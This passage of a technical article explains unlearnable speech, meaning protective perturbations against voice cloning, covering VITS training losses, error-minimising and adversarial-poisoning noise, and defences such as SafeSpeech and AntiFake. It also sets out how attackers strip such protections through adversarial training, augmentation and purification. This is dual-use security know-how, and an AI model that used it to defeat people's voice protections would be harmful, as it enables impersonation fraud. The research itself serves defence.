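# Unlearnable speech: protecting recordings against voice cloning by fine-tuning

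## Two ways to clone a voice, and what protecting a recording means

Unlearnable speech is recorded speech that someone has altered slightly before publishing it, so that a text-to-speech model trained on the recording fails to learn the speaker's voice. The alteration, called a protective perturbation, is a small signal added to the waveform that should make the recording useless for cloning but still fit for listening. Research on the idea is recent and responds to voice cloning, which has become cheap. In voice cloning, someone makes a text-to-speech model read any sentence in a particular person's voice. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which criminals used a synthetic voice to pose as a German company boss and got the head of a British subsidiary to transfer $243,000.

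There are two ways to clone a voice. Fine-tuning-based cloning trains a pretrained model further on minutes of the target's recordings, until its weights encode the voice. Zero-shot cloning gives a pretrained model one short clip of the target as a prompt, without changing its weights. A perturbation that disrupts one method may not disrupt the other, because fine-tuning stores the voice in the weights, while zero-shot cloning takes it from the prompt.

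### From text to waveform

A text-to-speech model is a neural network, or a chain of them, that stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection*, divide the usual system into a text analysis module, an acoustic model and a vocoder. The text analysis module spells out numbers and abbreviations and converts the words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The acoustic model uses the phonemes to predict a mel-spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency, with the frequencies spaced roughly as the ear hears them. The mel-spectrogram leaves out part of what a waveform contains, especially phase, so the vocoder has to generate a plausible waveform to match it.

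*Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (Kim, Kong and Son, 2021) joined these stages into one model, VITS, which has since become a standard test case for voice protection. VITS replaces the mel-spectrogram that older systems use between text and sound with latent variables, a sequence of vectors whose content is learned in training. A prior encoder predicts the latent variables from the phonemes, a duration predictor sets how long each phoneme lasts, and a decoder turns the latent variables into a waveform. Two more networks are used only in training. The posterior encoder computes latent variables from the spectrogram of a real recording, and the decoder learns to produce speech from these. The discriminator learns to tell the decoder's output from real speech.

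Once training ends, VITS drops the only modules that take in a recording. The finished model accepts text and, in its multi-speaker version, a choice among the speakers it was trained on. It has no input for a clip of a new speaker. This is why some models, such as VITS, can clone a new voice only through further training, or fine-tuning.

Zero-shot models do have such an input. The one in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) is a speaker encoder, a network that condenses a reference clip into a representation of the voice and passes it to the generator. Other models treat the clip as the opening of a recording and continue it. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Alania-2*, a paper on a commercial Turkish system. They found that the model skipped 21.9% of words when it continued the clip, against 1.7% when the clip only set the voice. With either method, the voice comes from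 the clip used as a prompt, and the model itself doesn't change. Fine-tuning stores the voice in the model's weights, or in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed, so the attacker can delete every recording and still have the voice.

### What fine-tuning learns from

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what it should be. VITS adds up five of them for its generator, which is everything except the discriminator:

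L = L_recon + L_kl + L_dur + L_adv + L_fm

- The reconstruction loss, L_recon = ‖x_mel − x̂_mel‖₁, is the sum of absolute differences between the mel-spectrogram of the real recording and that of the model's output.
- The KL loss (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the latent variables that the posterior encoder computes from the recording with those that the prior encoder predicts from the text, and so trains the text side to stand in for the recording.
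- The duration loss penalises wrong predictions of how long each phoneme lasts.
- The adversarial loss, (D(G(z)) − 1)² on average, is low when the discriminator D gives the generated waveform G(z) a score near 1, the score it should give real speech.
- The feature-matching loss measures how much the discriminator's internal activations differ between the real waveform and the generated one.

All five losses affect the voice to some degree, but some are easier for a defender to use than others. The duration loss takes its targets from an alignment between phonemes and latent variables. VITS finds this alignment by a discrete search, which passes no gradient back to the waveform, so a defender can't use it to work out how to change the recording. The reconstruction loss does provide a gradient because it compares the output with the recording directly, and generative text-to-speech models with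 very different architectures have some version of it.

To save time and memory, Kim and colleagues had VITS compute these losses on random fragments of a recording rather than the whole, a method called windowed training. Each step draws a fragment of the latent sequence 32 frames long, and the decoder produces only the matching piece of sound. At 256 samples per frame and a sampling rate of 22 kHz, that is 8,192 samples, or about 0.37 seconds. A ten-second recording holds about 27 such fragments end to end, and a fragment may start anywhere in the recording. GlowTTS, an older two-stage model also used in the protection experiments, trains on the whole utterance. The difference matters to the defender because a perturbation confined to one stretch of a recording will be absent from most of the fragments that a windowed model draws.

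An attacker who fine-tunes collects recordings, cuts them into utterances, pairs each with its transcript and resumes training from public weights. The amount of audio is modest. In the hardest test of protection in their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VITS on 117 clips of a single speaker, 16 minutes in all.

### How the two kinds of clone compare

Fine-tuning used to be the obvious way to get a close likeness of a voice. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes fine-tuning two open models, XTTSv2 and StyleTTS 2, on one to three hours of speech from each speaker. Both models can also clone a voice from a single clip, which is called zero-shot cloning, but the results matched the speaker poorly, and newer models did far better. Zero-shot cloning has kept improving since. *MiniMax-Speech* clones already scored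 about as high on similarity as real recordings of the speaker, and the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) claims higher similarity than previous versions of that open model.

The cleanest comparison uses one model to clone the same people both ways, as Saygili and colleagues did with four speakers. Their instant clones scored 0.651 for similarity to the speaker and their fine-tuned clones 0.770. The fine-tuned clones were slightly less clear, and a speech recogniser got 2.6% of their characters wrong, compared with 1.9% for the instant clones. Training the adapter on one to five minutes of speech took about two minutes on one graphics processor. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and four voices is very few, but Purwar and Choudhary (2026) also found that fine-tuning increased similarity. In *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, they fine-tuned the language-model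 part of an open system on six speakers, with between 3.5 and 18.5 hours of audio each. Similarity rose for all six, by as much as 0.108 for one and by a negligible 0.005 for another. Their results for sound quality were mixed. After fine-tuning, the predicted quality score fell markedly for two of the speakers in one set of tests but rose for every speaker in another.

Fine-tuning on more audio usually produces a closer clone. In *ZeSTA* (2026), using all of a speaker's recordings gave consistently higher similarity than using a tenth of them. But for one of the Alania-2 speakers, similarity was higher with 78 seconds of speech (0.72) than with 580 seconds (0.68), which Saygili and colleagues attribute to how well the training audio matched the recording session.

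Fine-tuning thus still produces a closer likeness, at least when the same model offers both methods, but an attacker who can't fine-tune no longer loses very much. If a defence works only against fine-tuning, the attacker can still use the other method.

### Two threat models

In security research, a threat model is a list of what each side can do and know. Each of the two kinds of cloning has its own threat model.

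| | Fine-tuning-based cloning | Zero-shot cloning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | A pre-trained model open to further training, recordings of the target, transcripts | A finished model, or access to a service that runs one, and a clip of the target |
| Audio needed | A minute or so at the least, up to hours | Seconds; Alania-2 accepts 3 to 30 |
| Where the voice ends up | In the weights | In the prompt |
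| What the perturbation must withstand | Many training steps that adapt the model to the protected recordings | One pass through a model that does not change |
| Who acts first | The speaker, by publishing | The speaker, by publishing |
| What the defender may change | The waveform only | The waveform only |
| What the defender does not know | The model, the training recipe, any clean-up of the audio | The model, any clean-up of the audio |

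Most of the difference in method comes from what the perturbation must withstand, which the table lists in its own row. Against zero-shot cloning, the defender can look for an adversarial example, an input altered to make a finished model give a wrong output, here the wrong speaker identity, as AntiFake does. In fine-tuning, the attacker's model keeps changing as it trains on the perturbed recordings, so there is no finished model to mislead. The defender instead wants an unlearnable example, a training sample altered so that a model trained on it fails to learn what the clean sample would have taught.

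In both settings the attacker has a large advantage because they act after the speaker. The speaker cannot recall a published recording, and the attacker may use a model that did not exist when the recording was published. Since the defender cannot know that model, they have to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model they do have. The protection then depends on transferability, which is how well a perturbation computed on one model works against another. The defender also cannot change the transcript, because listeners must still hear the same words.

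The threat model that Zhang and colleagues set out for SafeSpeech assumes a capable attacker in most respects. The attacker may notice the perturbation and try purification, which means processing the recording to remove it before cloning the voice. The attacker may also use training methods designed to resist tampered data, or conclude that the recordings have damaged the model, restore it to its original state and start again. However, the threat model favours the defender by assuming that the attacker has no unprotected recordings of the victim. That may be true for a private person who has published little, but it is false for a broadcaster or politician with years of clean audio online, and adding perturbations afterwards can't prevent cloning from that audio. Zhang and colleagues want unprotected samples to remain fully usable for training, which distinguishes their method from attempts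 to sabotage a model.

Defences against fine-tuning are also rare. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, by Pal, Juvela and colleagues, sorts ten protective methods by the kind of attacker they address, and only two, SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard, cover fine-tuned text-to-speech. Their table omits a third, Pivotal Objective Perturbation, the method in the 2024 paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues.

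### Two aims of protection

SafeSpeech distinguishes two aims in protecting a recording against cloning. Timbre protection means that a model fine-tuned on the protected audio should not produce speech that resembles the speaker. Quality protection means that the model should not produce usable speech at all, only output too noisy and garbled to pass for a person talking.

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier defences, built on adversarial examples, met only the first aim and only in the zero-shot case, so the attacker still got a clear voice, though it was a stranger's. They say this is dangerous because the attacker could look for new victims who sound like that voice, or use it as a disguise in telephone fraud. Neither reason is very strong. A fraudster who wants a clear voice belonging to nobody in particular can get one without stealing recordings, for instance by using Alania-2,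 which generates voices from a written description. The better argument for the second aim is that it gives the speaker a margin of safety. Listeners and software disagree about whether two voices sound alike, but a clone whose words are unintelligible cannot deceive anyone, even if it keeps some of the speaker's timbre.

### How loud the perturbation may be, and how a defender finds it

The speaker publishes x + δ, where x is the recording and δ is the perturbation. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any waveform sample. Pivotal Objective Perturbation and SafeSpeech both set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031, for waveforms scaled from −1 to 1.

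Within that limit the defender searches by projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from small random values for δ, adds them to the recording, runs the result through the surrogate model and computes a loss. The gradient then gives, for every waveform sample, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Each sample of δ moves one step of size η in that direction, and any value that has gone beyond the radius returns to its edge, which is the "projection":

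δ ← clip(δ − η · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Then the loop repeats, 200 times in the 2024 paper, changing δ while the surrogate's weights stay fixed. It aims to prevent learning by lowering the training loss, which is the idea behind error-minimising noise, first developed for images. The algorithm printed in the SafeSpeech paper is cruder than the standard one. It uses neither a step size nor the previous δ. It takes the negative sign of the gradient and clamps it to the radius, so practically every sample ends up at +ε or −ε.

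How audible the perturbation is depends on how loud the speech is. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of speech power divided by perturbation power, in decibels. A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. If speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, its power is 0.01. A perturbation that changes every sample by the full radius of 8/255 has a power of (8/255)², a little under 0.001, so the SNR is about 10 dB. The radius limits the change to each sample, but that alone does not guarantee that people will not hear the perturbation.

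### Measuring the clone

Speaker similarity (SIM) addresses the first aim. An encoder turns each of two recordings into a speaker embedding, a vector that represents the speaker's voice. SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated voices. SafeSpeech uses the ECAPA-TDNN encoder and counts a clone as successful when its SIM with the real speaker exceeds 0.25, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues credit to the paper that introduced the encoder. The attack success rate is the share of clones above this threshold.

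That threshold is low. Saygili and colleagues also use ECAPA embeddings, to check that a customer who wants a fine-tuned clone owns the voice, but with a threshold of 0.45. On their 13 speakers, this rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs. A clone scoring 0.35 would count as a successful theft under SafeSpeech's threshold but fail the Alania-2 check. The lower threshold is a stricter test of a defence, because the defender has to push the clone further from the speaker, but passing it doesn't show that a clone would open a voice lock or fool a relative.

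Scores from one encoder also do not carry over to another. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well zero-shot models reproduce queer and transgender voices, used three encoders to compare two groups of speakers. For one model, the same group scored significantly higher than the other with the first encoder, significantly lower with the second, and no differently with the third. Purwar and Choudhary rescale their cosine to run from 0 to 1, so their figures cannot be compared with the 0.25 threshold. Saygili and colleagues advise against reading much into differences below about 0.05, even when the scores come from the same encoder.

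The main measure for the second aim is the word error rate (WER). A speech recogniser transcribes the clone, and WER is the number of words added, removed or substituted, as a percentage of the words in the text the model was supposed to read (*Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech*, 2025). WER can exceed 100%. For example, if the text has ten words and the recogniser produces thirteen wrong words from a clone that is mostly noise, ten count as substitutions and three as additions, giving a WER of 130%. Zhang and colleagues reported a WER of 127.31% in 2024 for a relative of VITS trained on protected speech. A silent clone would score exactly 100%, because every word would count as removed. Any excess over 100% reflects how many surplus words the recogniser produces from noise, and does not mean that speech at 127% is harder to understand than speech at 100%.

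In practice, the scale does not start at zero either. On SafeSpeech's single-speaker test set, drawn from the LibriTTS corpus, the recogniser scored 15.8% on the real recordings and 20.2% on clones from a VITS model fine-tuned on clean audio. The clones' 20.2% and their SIM of 0.652 are the baseline for measuring the effect of protection.

Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) compares acoustic features of synthetic and real speech after stretching the two in time to align them. A higher score means they are less alike. Timbre, pronunciation and noise all affect the score, so it is useful for detecting a difference but poor for identifying its cause. The clean VITS clones in the same test had an MCD of 5.27.

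The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating that human listeners give. Kim and colleagues used a naturalness scale from 1 to 5, on which VITS trained on one speaker scored 4.43 and real recordings scored 4.46. The 2024 protection paper used a scale from 0 to 5, and some clones scored as low as 0.13, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Several papers, including Purwar and Choudhary's, replace the listeners with a network that predicts their ratings, which is cheaper but gives weaker evidence about what people hear. A defender wants a high MOS for the protected recording and a low one for the clone made from it.

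## Error-minimising noise: the idea taken from image classification

The idea behind unlearnable speech comes from research on photographs. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked whether someone could post a picture that looks normal to people but that a neural network can't learn from. They used image classifiers, which are networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "truck". A classifier trains on images labelled with their classes, and its loss is high when it gives the correct label a low probability.

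Researchers already knew from adversarial examples that noise can raise a model's loss. Huang and colleagues tried noise that lowers it, which they called error-minimising noise. If a sample's loss is already close to zero, training on it should barely change the model.

### The min-min problem

To find the noise, the defender solves this problem on a surrogate model:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ min_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

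Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, δᵢ its perturbation and θ the surrogate's weights. The inner minimisation adjusts the perturbations while the weights stay fixed, and the outer one adjusts the weights while the perturbations stay fixed. This is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another, and it is unusual because both levels lower the same loss.

The algorithm alternates between training the surrogate and updating the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, Huang and colleagues trained the surrogate for 10 steps and then updated the perturbation on every image by projected gradient descent, in 20 steps of ε/10 each. They repeated the cycle until the surrogate misclassified fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. Each round of surrogate training has to be short, because a surrogate that learned the images thoroughly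 would have a low loss without any perturbation.

Huang and colleagues made the noise in two forms. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own perturbation, while class-wise noise adds one shared perturbation to every image in a class. Generating sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10 took about 60% of the time needed to train a model normally, and generating class-wise noise took about 10%.

### A worked example

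A model with a single weight shows what the noise does. The model predicts θx, starts at θ = 1 and trains on one point, x = 2 and y = 4, with squared-error loss. The initial loss is (4 − 2)² = 4, and its gradient with respect to θ is −2x(y − θx) = −8. The gradient is negative, so raising θ lowers the loss, and training raises it until it reaches the correct weight, θ = 2.

Now the defender adds δ to x and leaves y alone. With δ = 1, the input is 3, the loss is 1 and the gradient is −6. Training raises θ only to 4/3, because 4/3 × 3 = 4. On the clean input, the trained model predicts 2.67 instead of 4. With δ = 2, the input is 4 and the prediction is already right, so the loss and gradient are 0. θ stays at 1, and the model still predicts 2 on the clean input.

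When δ = 1, the loss falls by three quarters but the gradient by only one quarter, so a low loss does not guarantee a small gradient. The protection can also work when the gradient at the attacker's starting weight is not zero. If the attacker starts from θ = 0.5 and trains on the point perturbed by δ = 2, the gradient is −16 and the weight moves quickly but ends at 1, which is wrong.

### What the noise did to image classifiers

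With ε at 8/255, adding sample-wise noise to the whole CIFAR-10 training set reduced the accuracy on clean test images of ResNet-18, a common image network, from 94.77% to 19.93%. Guessing would give 10%. Class-wise noise reduced it to 16.42%. Huang and colleagues computed the noise using a ResNet-18, but it also worked against other networks. Trained on the sample-wise version, a DenseNet-121 reached 20.25% and a VGG-11 reached 29.00%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with ε doubled, class-wise noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

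The results were very different when only part of the data was protected. With noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, the model reached 86.85% accuracy. A model trained on the clean 20% alone reached 84.30%, so the protected images added about 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues take this as a success, because the protected images remained nearly useless. But it also means an attacker can do well with a modest share of clean data.

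The protection worked when it covered every picture in one class. A model trained with noise on all the bird pictures and no others misclassified most birds but still recognised the other nine classes. In a test on faces, Huang and colleagues protected all the training pictures of 50 of the 10,575 people. The model recognised those 50 people in 16% of clean test pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else.

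Speakers who protect all their recordings are in a similar position to the 50 people. But Huang and colleagues also tested face verification, in which a network turns two pictures into vectors and compares them to decide whether they show the same person. The network still verified the 50 protected people well, though less well than the others, because it had learned from more than 10,000 clean faces how to describe a face in general, which was enough to describe new ones. Verification fell to roughly chance only when the noise covered everyone in the training set. Pretrained text-to-speech models pose the same difficulty, since they have learned from many other speakers before the attacker fine-tunes them on the victim.

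### Raising the loss instead

Huang and colleagues also tried error-maximising noise and found that it hardly hindered training when each image had its own perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion a few months later. Its method is adversarial poisoning, which later speech papers call AdvPoison. The defender trains a model on clean data, freezes it and perturbs each image to raise the frozen model's loss, with no need to alternate between training and perturbing. A targeted variant lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, so that a picture of a dog might acquire features that the model associates with cats.

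On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, adversarial poisoning left a ResNet-18 with 6.25% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, compared with 19.85% for error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion partly because they optimised their error-maximising noise for 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and randomly transformed the images during optimisation.

The poisoned model learned to classify 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but it classified only 6.16% of the same images correctly without the perturbation. Fowl and colleagues attribute this gap to the features that the noise adds. If perturbed dog images carry cat features but keep the label "dog", the model learns to associate cat features with that label and then classifies clean cat images as dogs. When they relabelled the perturbed images with the classes that the frozen model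 assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

*Self-Ensemble Protection* (SEP; Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single frozen model with 15 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, saved at equal intervals in one training run, because the attacker's model also passes through many states during training. It perturbed each image so that all 15 checkpoints would misclassify it. The checkpoints' gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions, about as different as those of separate network designs, so one run provided the variety of several models. SEP also pushed each image's internal features towards the average features of a wrong class. At a radius of only 2/255, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 14.68%, compared with 41.35% for the best earlier method. AdvPoison and SEP both became baselines for protecting speech.

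### No gradient, or a shortcut

There are two explanations of why error-minimising noise works. Huang and colleagues' own explanation is that the gradient vanishes. If the perturbation brings the loss close to zero, training has no error to correct and the weights stay as they were, as in the example with δ = 2.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argue that the model does learn a shortcut from noise to label. The example with δ = 1 is a simple version. After training, the real input contributes 2.67 to the prediction and the perturbation contributes the remaining 1.33, which is missing when the input is clean.

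Yu and colleagues tried to predict each image's label from the perturbation alone. A linear model, a very simple classifier, predicted the label from error-minimising noise with 100% accuracy on the data it was fitted to. On the clean pictures, its accuracy was 49.9%. Huang and colleagues had recognised that class-wise noise was linked to the label, but thought that sample-wise noise had no explicit correlation with it.

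To test whether a shortcut is enough by itself, Yu and colleagues generated simple patterns that differed by class, without using a surrogate model or the images. These patterns reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54%, lower than error-minimising noise did. They took under three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. Yu and colleagues did not adjust the patterns to lower any model's loss, so a vanishing gradient at the start of training cannot explain their effect.

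If the gradient vanishes, the attacker's weights hardly move, and the protection should be strongest when the attacker starts from weights close to the surrogate's. If the model instead learns a shortcut, its weights move a long way and it performs well on any data that carries the noise. The shortcut explanation has better evidence for classifiers trained from random weights. Those models start with a high loss on perturbed images too, so they must learn something to reduce it.

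### What removes the protection from images

Adversarial training is the most effective countermeasure these papers report. At each step, the attacker finds the small change to each training image that most increases the current model's loss, then trains on the changed image. This stops the model from relying on features that a small change can erase, such as the defender's noise. Data augmentation, which changes training images at random, takes less computation but helps less. Examples include Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, and Cutout, which blanks out a square.

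The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures after training on protected ones. The figures for error-minimising noise are for the sample-wise form and come from Huang and colleagues. Those for adversarial poisoning are for the targeted form and come from Fowl and colleagues.

| Attacker's training method | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.93% | 7.25% |
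| Cutout | 19.30% | 8.11% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 10.09% |
| Mixup | 58.51% | 15.86% |
| Adversarial training | about 85% | 83.01% |

Class-wise noise resisted augmentation better, and no method in Huang and colleagues' tests raised accuracy above 23%. Adversarial training requires much more computation from the attacker and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On small images, though, a classifier with 85% accuracy is usable.

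Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed compression as another countermeasure in 2023, calling it "image shortcut squeezing". Compressing an image discards fine detail and may remove a faint perturbation too. An attacker may also learn to reverse the protection. According to *BridgePure* (2024), a limited leak can break a protection tool even if the attacker cannot see how the tool works.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make the noise withstand adversarial training by including it in the defender's problem:

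min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ min_{‖δᵢᵘ‖ ≤ ρ_u} max_{‖δᵢᵃ‖ ≤ ρ_a} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢᵘ + δᵢᵃ), yᵢ)

The defender chooses δᵘ so that the loss stays low even after the attacker adds the change δᵃ that raises it most. In tests by Fu and colleagues, this noise continued to protect images as the maximum size of δᵃ grew, while three earlier kinds gradually stopped working. Ordinary augmentation could still defeat it, so they also averaged the loss over random transformations of the image when choosing δᵘ.

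Their analysis also shows that the defender's radius ρ_u has to be larger than the attacker's radius ρ_a. Otherwise the attacker can choose δᵃ = −δᵘ, which cancels the protection exactly, so the worst-case loss can never fall below the loss on the clean image. The defender has to keep ρ_u small enough for the image to look normal, but the attacker can choose a larger radius and lose only accuracy and computing time.

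Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, perturb images to raise the Bayes error, the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make because the classes overlap. The Bayes error depends on the data, not on any one model, so a guarantee about it does not require guessing the attacker's network. They prove that their method raises this error and report that the protection survives mixing with clean samples, which they say defeats earlier methods. The proof concerns classification error and does not carry over directly to a model that generates sound.

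*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that images protected against classification remain useful for training models on other tasks, such as finding or outlining objects. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes unlearnable examples as vulnerable to pretraining and proposes a method called BAIT for designing them. This vulnerability matters a great deal for voice cloning by fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model. Researchers also continue to develop countermeasures to unlearnable data, as in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

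### The first versions for audio

Gokul and Dubnov (2024) describe their method, *PosCUDA*, as the first to make audio datasets unlearnable. It builds the shortcut directly, without optimising any noise. For each class, a private key determines a random blurring filter and a position. The defender blurs 240 consecutive samples at that position in every clip of the class and leaves the rest of the clip unchanged.

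They tested PosCUDA on one-second recordings of 35 spoken commands. With the weaker of two blur settings, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 90.52% to 7.14%, but the accuracy of a transformer, now the dominant design in much of machine learning, fell only from 66.80% to 60.77%. The stronger setting reduced the transformer's accuracy to 32.29%. The protection therefore depended heavily on which network the attacker chose.

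Gokul and Dubnov also provide some of the clearest evidence for the shortcut explanation. When they blurred the test clips the same way as the training clips, the convolutional network scored 99.8%. When they gave each class another class's blur, it failed again, because it had learned to recognise the blur and not the words.

The method is poorly suited to voice cloning. Gokul and Dubnov acknowledge that an attacker can cut the blurred patch out of a long recording and train on the rest, and that the method works only for supervised models that discriminate between classes. Training on short windows of the recording would weaken the protection further, because few windows would contain the patch.

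In *HiddenSpeaker*, Zhang and Huang (2024) used error-minimising noise to try to stop people from training speaker verification models on speech collected without consent. These models decide whether two recordings come from the same person. They are trained to classify recordings by speaker, so each recording has a label and the method applies almost unchanged. One of the models tested was ECAPA-TDNN, the encoder that SafeSpeech uses to measure similarity.

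Zhang and Huang simplified the bi-level problem by dropping the outer minimisation, so the surrogate's weights stay fixed and only the perturbation changes. This took about 70 milliseconds per recording. Pivotal Objective Perturbation uses the same single-level search for speech synthesis. To make the noise harder to hear, Zhang and Huang also added two terms to the loss, one to keep the spectrum close to the original and one to keep the speech intelligible. With these terms, the SNR rose from about 22 to 26.5 dB. The perturbation radius was 0.005, about a sixth of the 8/255 common in later work on cloning.

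Zhang and Huang measured the damage by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a verifier accepts impostors as often as it rejects the true speaker. Training ECAPA-TDNN on protected recordings of 1,211 speakers raised this rate from 4.83% to 24.92%, whereas random noise raised it only to 5.26%. Noise computed on a different surrogate raised it to 26.38%. In another test, they computed noise from a single recording of each speaker and added it to all of that speaker's recordings, and the error rate still reached at least 20%.

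Zhang and Huang consider a model with such error rates useless, which is fair for a security product. But guessing would give a 50% error rate, so the model had still learned a good deal about voices. The test also favoured the defender. It protected every speaker in the training set, and the face experiments suggest that protection would help much less if only a few people among thousands had it. The attacker trained on the same fixed section of each recording for which the defender had computed the noise, and Zhang and Huang leave data augmentation, which is common in speaker verification, to future work.

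### From labels to recordings

In image classification, the perturbation changes the input xᵢ while the target yᵢ stays the same. A text-to-speech model's target is the recording rather than a class, so the perturbation changes what the model learns to produce. In VITS, the recording is also the posterior encoder's input during training, so the perturbation changes both the input and the target in the loss.

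Success also means something different for generative models. Protection of an image dataset succeeds if a classifier trained on it performs badly on clean pictures. For generative models, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), successful protection results in poor output, failed personalisation or fine-tuning that goes in the wrong direction.

Some of the image methods rely partly on class labels, which voice cloning lacks. Targeted adversarial poisoning needs a wrong class to aim at, and SEP needs the average features of such a class. Only the general aim of raising the loss carries over to speech unchanged. The shortcut explanation also applies less well to speech, because all the recordings that an attacker uses to clone one person come from the same speaker, so there is no speaker label for the noise to predict.

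The vanishing-gradient explanation fits speech better in one respect, because an attacker who fine-tunes starts from public weights, and the defender may be able to compute the perturbation on the same weights. But the reconstruction loss sums absolute differences, and an absolute difference has the same slope whatever its size. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't necessarily shrink the gradient, which vanishes only where the output matches the recording exactly. VITS also trains on four other losses, and a perturbation that lowers the reconstruction loss may not lower those.

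## AntiFake: perturbing recordings against zero-shot cloning

Many zero-shot models get the voice from a speaker encoder, so perturbing a clip to shift its embedding should also change the clone's voice. *Defending Your Voice* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a single encoder. Its method, AttackVC, was a defence against voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording and needs no text. According to Zhang and colleagues, AttackVC picks a random speaker of the opposite gender and perturbs the victim's recording until its embedding resembles that speaker's. In *AntiFake*, Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) object that such a perturbation is specific to one model. They designed AntiFake to work against unknown models.

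### What AntiFake optimises

Yu and colleagues write the problem as

max_δ D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α·M(δ)

Here g is the speaker encoder, D is the distance between two embeddings, M measures how audible the perturbation is, and α balances protection against sound quality. The protected recording must still sound like the speaker, while a clone made from it must sound like someone else and fail speaker verification. AntiFake changes the embedding rather than optimising the clone directly, and the user listens to a test clone at the end to judge whether the voice is different enough.

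Pushing the embedding as far away as possible can make synthesis fail altogether, leaving silence or a whistling noise. Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it could alert the attacker. SafeSpeech, by contrast, is designed to make the clone unusable. This argument for stealth is fairly weak, since an attacker who knows the victim's voice will also notice a clone that sounds like someone else. It is stronger for attackers who make clones in bulk and don't listen to them.

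AntiFake has two ways of limiting the shift. The threshold scheme minimises

L_identity = ELU(T − D(g(x + δ), g(x)))

where T is the desired distance and ELU(u) equals u when u is positive and a(eᵘ − 1) otherwise. Suppose that T = 5 and a = 1. The loss is 2 at a distance of 3 and 0 at a distance of 5. At a distance of 8 it is about −0.95, and it can never fall below −1, so there is almost nothing to gain from going further.

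The target scheme takes a recording x_T of another speaker and minimises D(g(x + δ), g(x_T)). Because g(x_T) is the embedding of a real person's voice, the clone should sound more natural. But fewer perturbations lead to one particular voice, so the search may get stuck or need louder noise.

To choose the target, AntiFake draws five random sentences, each by a different speaker, from public collections of speech. It ranks them by how far their embeddings lie from the user's, and the user rates how different each voice sounds from their own on a scale from 1 to 5. AntiFake then combines the ranking and the ratings using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a standard method for weighing several criteria by comparing options in pairs. The target is the most dissimilar of only five voices, so the collections may contain much more dissimilar ones.

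### Unknown encoders and audible noise

AntiFake computes the perturbation on four encoders at once. The encoders differ in architecture, training data and embedding length, which ranges from 128 to 1,024 numbers. Yu and colleagues assume that good encoders all separate speakers in similar ways, so a perturbation that misleads four different encoders will probably mislead a fifth. Their own analysis supports this only in part, because none of the four standard sets of acoustic features they compared mattered for every encoder.

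Many synthesisers cut the clip into segments, compute an embedding for each and combine the results. Yu and colleagues found that optimising only the combined embedding tended to stall, because segments that had already moved far made up for others that had barely moved. AntiFake therefore gives each segment a weight:

wᵢ = [1 / (dᵢ + c)] / Σₖ [1 / (dₖ + c)]

Here dᵢ is how far the embedding of segment i has moved from its original position, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one segment has moved by 1 and another by 3, their weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the next step works mainly on the segment that has moved less.

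AntiFake penalises audible noise instead of setting a fixed perturbation radius. Yu and colleagues found that noise limited only by its size was still audible, because people hear some frequencies much better than others. Their penalty is

L_percept = Σₖ W(fₖ)·|δ(fₖ)|

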